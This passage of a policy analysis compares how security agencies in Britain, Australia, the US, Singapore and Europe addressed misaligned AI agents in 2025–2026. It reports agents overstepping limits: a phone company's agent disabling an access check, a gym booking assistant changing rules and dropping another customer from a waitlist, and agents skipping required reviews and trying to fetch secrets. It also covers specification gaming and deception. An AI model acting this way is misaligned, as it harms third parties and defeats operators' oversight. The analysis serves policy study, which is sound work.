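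Network isolation would have done little for the phone company, because its agent needed access to customer accounts and the access check was part of the same system. Narrower permissions would have worked, and so would a system-enforced red line around the access check. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are around to supervise. This is good advice in general, but it might not have helped the phone company, whose agent did all its damage in one afternoon.

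The NCSC recommends that organizations make their agents easy for outsiders to identify, for example by adding identifying information to the agents' messages. This helps people whose systems an agent has disturbed find out whom to contact, but it does little to protect the organization itself from attackers. The recommendation makes most sense if the NCSC expected some organizations' own agents to cause trouble for others, as AISI's agents had done while using invented identities.

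The NCSC's incident advice is also broader than that in the joint guidance, which asked for procedures for "agent compromise". The NCSC says an organization should always be able to "pull the plug" if somebody detects or reports an incident, so nobody has to establish first that the agent was compromised. Under this advice, the phone company could have stopped its agent as soon as a customer complained and looked for the cause later.

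The interim advice therefore *names the risk and gives controls aimed at it*, consistently from its scope to its incident procedures. But the NCSC attributes unintended behavior largely to unclear goals, much as Singapore's CSA attributes it to ambiguous instructions, and this doesn't account for an agent that understands a clear rule and breaks it. The technical limits would restrain such an agent. However, the advice, at least as Turner describes it, includes no test for finding one, even though Whitehouse had mentioned deception two weeks earlier.

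### ASD and the gym booking

ASD's August 11 notice shows how one of the agencies behind the joint guidance interpreted the passage on misalignment in a real case.

The case was much smaller than the break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News had reported the day before that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD (2026) said the incident highlighted the joint guidance's risks of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", and warned of specification gaming.

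This is a smaller version of the phone company's shortcut. The user wanted a place in a class, and the assistant got it by changing things that nobody had said it could change. ASD issued its notice even though there was no evidence of a hacker and nobody had lost much more than a place in a queue. In it, ASD names the risk and gives controls for it, particularly that a person should review and approve an agent's actions when they could affect other people or outside services.

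The gym case also shows a problem with the joint guidance's basic rule, which ASD repeats for individuals, that people should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, so a careful user who followed the rule could easily have made the same request. The risk came from how the agent did the task and from weaknesses in someone else's system.

ASD seems to have recognized this, because much of the notice is for organizations that provide online services. ASD tells them that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and on a large scale, and recommends scanning software for flaws and authenticating users properly. The gym needs much the same defenses against a customer's overeager assistant as against a criminal's tool. But the assistant's owner needs to know about specification gaming, which ASD explains in language a gym member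 could follow.

### The autumn

The NCSC said in August that it was working with partners on formal guidance to replace the interim advice. News searches on December 4, 2026 found no sign that the formal guidance had been published.

The NCSC's other AI publications that autumn were mostly about attackers and how to stop them. But its September advice to security teams on using agents for defense also warned that, even without an attacker, an agent can break the systems it is supposed to protect. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, proposed estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the safest first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He admitted that researchers still need ways to prove that a "low risk" action really is low risk.

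On November 24, the NCSC published advice on tools such as ARTEX, which use groups of agents to find weaknesses in computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that security testers built these tools for legitimate work and criminals later adopted them. These agents do exactly what their users want, so the advice doesn't cover agents that take shortcuts their users didn't intend. A reader who searched for the NCSC's latest guidance on agents in December could have found this document and concluded that the agency cared only about criminals.

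The NCSC's annual report has the same emphasis. It covers the year to the end of August, which includes the summer's incidents, but its main warning about AI is that it makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

There is a good reason for this emphasis. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An agency with limited staff would reasonably deal with those first. The August advice on misbehaving agents still stands, but the NCSC has had more urgent things to publicize.

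It is harder to establish how quickly the other agencies responded. The American agencies had published their practices for AI laboratories by October, but it is unclear whether CISA, the NSA or CAISI made separate statements in the weeks after the incidents, or whether ENISA, Germany's BSI or Singapore's CSA responded at all. The speed of the British and Australian agencies therefore does not show that the others ignored the problem.

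### Washington and Brussels

In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American testers had finished, TechRadar reports. This threatened AISI's work. It could also have affected the NCSC, because its August advice had followed an incident that AISI could discover only by testing powerful models with their safeguards off. By October 12, Britain had persuaded the White House to change its position, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

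The American government preferred companies to police themselves. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives CISA and the NSA no new power over a laboratory whose agents break into other people's systems. Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House saw advanced AI as a national security matter, but it doesn't show whether the White House was more worried about foreign rivals or about misaligned agents.

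The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents would have been a natural first test of that power, but it is unclear whether the Commission used it. In TechRadar, an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot favors the continual risk assessment in those rules over a "red button" for shutting AI down.

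### The kill switch and the British Bill

Britain argued about the law more publicly because the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already before Parliament. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported in September that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's amendment for a "kill switch", arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it abroad.

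The NCSC advises companies to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent they run, but a minister who used a kill switch on a widely used model would also stop every other organization's work with it, including security work. The ThoughtSpot executive adds that a big company may run thousands of connected models and agents, so it needs to be able to cut off one without affecting the rest.

The government made its own proposals on October 12 in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, warned of serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Agents can do either without an attacker. He said the government was working with the NCSC and AISI on plans to respond when agents cause serious harm.

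Narayan also said that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with "loss of control risks" and near misses. The accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes loss of control as cases "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This description does not cover the phone company's agent, since nobody was watching it and it had no oversight to evade.

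Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the proposals contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She told ITPro that incident reporting might end up applying only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services. An energy company would then have to report that an agent had broken in, but the laboratory that lost track of the agent might not have to report anything.

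Telecompaper reports that the UK government proposed an amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that secondary legislation will set out the details. Smith (2026) objected in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

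Miller, in *Cyber security*, made nearly the opposite complaint after the Commons debated the Bill in late November. He writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, and that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Miller's company, HelmGuard, had found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. Its defenses stopped that attempt. Nothing had happened that would count as an incident, so any report from the company would be voluntary.

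Both critics could be right, since a clause can give ministers wide powers but let them use those powers only in a narrow set of cases. It is hard to tell how narrow that set is here. According to Miller, the minister could not immediately give the Commons an example of what the clause would capture and said he might have to write to the MP who had asked.

The phone company's shortcut would be a useful example for that letter. Miller's reading is that the clause doesn't cover it, because the company never supervised the agent's changes to the access check. The Bill's general reporting rules depend mainly on the harm to an operator's systems, so they could cover the shortcut without mentioning AI. The clause was written for misbehaving agents, but it might cover fewer of them than the general rules, which were written with attackers in mind.

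Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up the subject on November 30, after AISI briefed him that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement. He wanted international agreement on four "guardrails", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The first addresses misalignment: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham asked AISI, not the NCSC, to publish details of new international standards. The government's National Cyber Action Plan was due the following week.

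## How far mandates, institutes and politics explain the differences

In the table, "by effect" again means that a document covers misaligned agents only through the harm they cause.

| Date | Document and issuer | Audience | Legal force | Answer on misbehavior without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Code of practice on AI cyber security (UK technology department with the NCSC) | Developers and operators of AI | Voluntary | By effect |
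| March 2025 | Taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST) | People who build or defend AI systems | Voluntary | Excluded |
| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA, NCSC and others) | Organizations that build or use AI | Voluntary | Covers accidental data drift, but not agents' goals |
| July 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission) | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary, but helps signatories show compliance with the AI Act | Named, with controls |
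| 2025 | Zero trust principles (BSI and ANSSI) | Organizations that build or run language model systems | Voluntary | Excluded |
| October 2025 | Annual threat landscape (ENISA) | Security managers and policymakers | None | Excluded |
| October 2025 (draft), June 2026 (final) | Addendum on securing agents (CSA) | System owners | Voluntary | By effect, with AI safety set aside |
| January 2026 | Request for information (CAISI) | Developers, deployers and security researchers | None | Named |
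| January 2026 | Governance framework for agents (IMDA) | Organizations that deploy agents | Voluntary | Named, with controls, but mostly as mistakes |
| May 2026 | Joint guidance (CISA, NSA, NCSC and three others) | Developers, vendors and operators | Voluntary | Named, with controls |
| August 2026 | Interim advice on agents (NCSC) | Designers and operators of agents | Voluntary | Named, with controls |
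| By October 2026 | Incident practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Mainly AI laboratories | Voluntary | Named, with controls |

Legal force explains little of the difference, because almost all of this guidance is voluntary. Voluntary guidance can still acquire legal weight. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and expect government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. That prospect might make an agency hesitate to include a risk as hard to test for as misalignment, though this is only a guess, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, named the risk anyway.

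### Mandates

CISA, the NSA and Singapore's CSA work under laws whose definitions mostly depend on whether somebody acted without authority, while the definitions in the rules that apply to Britain's NCSC and the EU's ENISA depend on damage. If these definitions determined the scope of guidance, CISA, the NSA and CSA would probably publish narrower guidance than the NCSC and ENISA.

CSA and the NCSC fit this pattern, but the others don't. ENISA has the broadest definition of the five, yet its threat landscape is about adversaries. CISA and the NSA have narrower definitions and still co-wrote guidance on goal misalignment and deception.

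The same agencies' advice also changed within a year, although their mandates stayed much the same. In May 2025, advice on AI data from CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and their Australian and New Zealand counterparts didn't cover misaligned objectives. In May 2026, they and Canada's agency covered the subject at length. The topic explains part of the difference, since advice about data has little reason to discuss an agent's goals.

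The law may matter more for incident response than for general advice. The joint guidance's wording on "agent compromise" is close to the American idea of an incident, while the NCSC's own summary uses broader wording, closer to British rules, which also cover accidents. Perhaps American authors used their own legal terms in the joint text, but we don't know who wrote that passage. By October, CISA and the NSA had also issued incident practices for agents that nobody had compromised, so their statutes evidently didn't prevent them from doing so.

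Standards bodies do not consistently write more broadly than security agencies. NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks, and CAISI named misaligned objectives ten months later. CAISI cited NIST's general functions, including helping industry to improve product quality, as part of the legal basis for its request. An agent that switches off a customer's safeguards is a poor product whether or not it is a security threat, so this mandate is easily broad enough to cover misalignment. But NIST had the same mandate when it wrote the taxonomy, and it still chose a subject that excluded misalignment.

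### Ties to testing institutes

People who test AI models see them misbehave when nobody is attacking them, so an agency with close ties to a testing institute might name misalignment sooner.

CAISI is both a testing institute and part of a standards body. *Mitigating risks of AI agent systems* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, describes CAISI's role in helping industry with testing and collaborative research on commercial AI. CAISI had also come across agents that cheated in evaluations. Its request is therefore little help in choosing between the institute explanation and the idea that standards bodies write more broadly, because it fits both equally well.

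The joint guidance came four months after CAISI's request, and the agencies that wrote it had ways of learning what the institutes knew. CISA and the NSA belonged to a task force that CAISI had set up, and the NCSC and AISI were partners in a research laboratory. But the further reading in the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published includes nothing by AISI or CAISI, though it does include NIST's general framework for AI risk, the British code of practice, and catalogs from OWASP and MITRE.

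The vocabulary of the guidance is a weaker clue. The agencies recommend "capability elicitation", which means trying hard to find the most a model can do, and suggest "Best-of-N sampling", in which testers take the best of several responses to the same prompt. Few network defenders would use these terms, which come from the evaluation of advanced models. At least one author evidently knew that research, but both AI companies and institutes publish it.

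The advice to use hazard analysis may have come from within a security agency, because the reading list includes the NCSC's page on system-driven risk management.

The evidence of cooperation is better from later in 2026. The NCSC's interim advice followed AISI's incident, and CAISI developed the practices for AI laboratories that it issued with the NSA and CISA. But the security agencies in both countries had already named misalignment in May, so institute ties may better explain how quickly and thoroughly they followed up than why they raised the subject. Australia's agency responded within a day to a news story about a gym booking, so an institute wasn't essential for a fast response.

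Singapore fits the explanation, because its AI Safety Institute was closer to IMDA than to CSA, and IMDA wrote the broader document. France doesn't fit. ANSSI is a member of INESIA, the AI evaluation institute that France set up in early 2025, so it has a closer formal tie to its national institute than the NCSC has to AISI. Yet ANSSI's paper with Germany's BSI that year was about attackers. INESIA was very new then, so it may have had few findings to share.

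### Politics

American politics probably did not keep security officials from discussing misaligned AI. CISA, the NSA and Britain's NCSC signed the same passage on misaligned agents, even though the US administration had turned against the language of AI safety while the British government still funded alignment research. CAISI had already mentioned misaligned objectives in January, seven months after the commerce secretary took "safety" out of its name.

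NIST dropped misaligned goals from a draft under President Biden and CAISI returned to them under President Trump, which is the opposite of what a political explanation would lead us to expect. Politics doesn't explain Singapore's approach well either, because its government hosted international talks on AI safety and its cyber agency then set the subject aside.

MeriTalk's report on CAISI's request suggests why the administration might not have minded. It presents the request as part of the shift from existential risks to security practices, and quotes "misaligned objectives" without treating the phrase as an exception to it. An agent that deletes a company's database is a present problem that NIST can measure, and businesses will want to avoid it whatever they think about existential risks.

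Politics may still have affected the US agencies' wording. CAISI and CISA both presented agent security as a way to support American adoption of AI. An official in Washington who wanted to keep working on misalignment would have had good reason to describe it that way.

But agencies can use plain security language for reasons other than political caution. The NCSC also left technical terms for misalignment out of its own summary of the joint guidance, probably because the summary was for a general audience.

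Any effect on budgets is unknown. The effect on follow-through is easier to see, though the American record is mixed. CAISI, the NSA and CISA produced practices for AI laboratories within months of the summer's incidents, but the practices were voluntary, as was the accord the president signed with technology companies. An administration that dislikes regulation can let its agencies describe misalignment frankly, because the description doesn't oblige anyone to act.

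In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde use the term *securitization* for the process by which an issue becomes a security matter. Somebody presents the issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts that it justifies extraordinary measures. The idea does not fit the agencies' guidance well, because the guidance recommends ordinary measures like narrower permissions and better logs. Nor does it fit the renamed institutes well, since ministers mainly used the word "security" to narrow the institutes' agenda. It fits much better with the members of the House of Lords who wanted emergency powers to shut down AI systems.

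### Dates

The differences in the table match publication dates more closely than mandates, institute ties or politics. No security agency document from 2025 clearly named misaligned objectives. In 2026, the joint guidance, the NCSC's interim advice and the American incident practices all did. CSA's final addendum is an exception, but CSA drafted it in 2025 and there is no sign that its scope changed afterwards. The European Commission's code covered misaligned objectives early, but the Commission isn't a security agency, and specialists in AI risk helped lead the drafting.

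Between 2025 and 2026, companies gave agents more access to their systems, researchers published more evidence of deception by models, and CAISI described the problem in official security language. Any of these could have influenced the agencies, so dates alone don't explain the differences. A document's topic also mattered. The NCSC's November 2026 advice on hacking tools was about criminals, although the agency had already written about misaligned agents twice.

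### Audiences

A document's audience doesn't determine whether it covers misalignment. The EU code and the American incident practices address the subject mainly to companies that build models, which can change how a model behaves. But IMDA and the NCSC wrote about unintended behavior for organizations that deploy agents.

A document's intended audience does seem to affect which version of the problem it covers. The EU code, written for builders, deals mostly with models that people can no longer control. IMDA and the NCSC wrote for deployers and were more concerned with agents that misread their instructions or meet a goal in an unwelcome way.

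The difference also appears within the joint guidance, which labels each part by audience. The test for specification gaming is in a part for developers and vendors, and the incident procedures for "agent compromise" are in one for vendors and operators. However, operators also get the advice on monitoring an agent for changes in its goals, so the division is far from complete.

### A second national body

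CSA may have left misalignment out because another part of the government was responsible for it. Although IMDA's framework for agents appeared after CSA's draft, it builds on a general framework from 2020, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI*. IMDA had therefore been publishing on AI governance for four years when CSA first set AI safety aside in its 2024 guidelines.

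That makes a division of labor more plausible, but the two bodies didn't divide the subject neatly. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) lists unauthorized payments and the theft of personal data among the risks in IMDA's framework. A cyber agency would normally consider both part of its remit.

This explanation also fits poorly outside Singapore. The NCSC could have left misalignment to AISI, and CISA to CAISI, but neither did. Every jurisdiction in the comparison has a second body, so having one can't explain why their security agencies differ. The differences might depend on whether each agency regards the other body's work as a substitute for its own, but there is little evidence about that.

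A simpler explanation may be that CSA's addendum extends its 2024 guidelines, and an agency that extends a document tends to keep its scope. The joint guidance was a new document, with no earlier scope to keep.

### Borrowed vocabulary

The agencies' wording is easier to trace than their motives. CSA's pairing of rogue actions with data disclosure may come from Google, since *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) used it five months before CSA's draft appeared.

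According to *Securing Agentic AI*, CSA developed the addendum with industry, government and international partners, so these partners could have suggested the terms. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google helped to found, also repeated almost word for word in its comment to CAISI the definition of rogue actions that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes from Google's paper.

Google's online questionnaire, *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, gives two kinds of cause for a rogue action. An agent may depart from its user's intent accidentally, by hallucinating or reasoning badly, or because an attacker planted instructions in something it read. An agent that reasons well toward a goal nobody wanted doesn't fit neatly into either category.

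CSA's definition mentions ambiguous or malicious instructions and has much the same gap. If CSA did take the term from Google, that could explain why its addendum covers more than attackers but not misaligned objectives. Singapore's law and politics each explain that combination less well.

An agency can recommend a list without adopting its definitions, though. The six agencies recommended OWASP's top ten but didn't use "rogue agents" in OWASP's sense.

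### Officials' own accounts

Officials have said little publicly about why they drew these boundaries. Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI prepare for post quantum era* reports a speech in which the minister, Josephine Teo, raised the problem of accountability when "systems malfunction and humans lose control". The article then presents CSA's addendum as a response.

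The addendum doesn't specifically address AI safety, of which loss of control is a central concern. The journalist, rather than Teo, may have connected the speech to the addendum. But if Teo made the connection herself, she was describing a broader document than the one CSA had drafted.

CAISI came closest to explaining its scope when it said it wanted to focus on what is new about agents. Misalignment clearly counts as new, because ordinary software doesn't learn its own objectives.

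One possible explanation, which doesn't depend on statutes or presidents, is that the agencies started from different questions. An agency that starts by asking how attackers might exploit agents will probably miss misalignment, which it would probably come across if it started by asking what is new about agents. BSI, ANSSI and CSA mostly started from attacks, while IMDA started from what an agent might do wrong, and its guidance is broader. This explanation is only partial because it doesn't account for why the agencies started from different questions.

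CAISI also asked the public how other countries were addressing agent security, and about the benefits and drawbacks of their approaches. The responses could help explain these differences, but the question wasn't among CAISI's nine priorities. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's index of the comments, OpenAI answered the neighbouring questions on government collaboration and research but not this one.

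### Twelve documents and few independent cases

The twelve documents in the table reflect far fewer independent decisions. The NCSC helped to write four of the documents, and CISA and the NSA helped with three each. These agencies may agree only because they wrote the text together. Agencies can also learn from one another without leaving a record, so even documents with different authors may not be independent.

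With only four jurisdictions and at least seven possible explanations, some explanations will fit by luck. A few of the answers in the table are also debatable, including the one for CSA. CSA's draft addendum probably included OWASP's whole list of threats, which has an entry on misaligned and deceptive behavior. If that entry counts, CSA named the risk in October 2025, before any other security agency in the table. The explanation by date would then fail, and the explanation by mandate would fit only one agency instead of two.

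The evidence can still rule out some strong claims. A law that defines threats by unauthorized action doesn't prevent an agency from advising on misaligned agents, since CISA and the NSA have done so. A government's dislike of the word "safety" doesn't prevent it either, and a formal tie to a testing institute doesn't guarantee such advice. One counterexample is enough to refute each claim, but showing what caused the differences would require drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who wrote the guidance.

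Future documents could also help distinguish between these explanations. BSI has said it is working on security criteria for agents. If BSI includes misaligned objectives in them without any change in its mandate, that would favor the explanation that ideas spread over time. If CSA revises its addendum now that IMDA's framework is public and still keeps the exclusion, a deliberate division of labor would look more likely.
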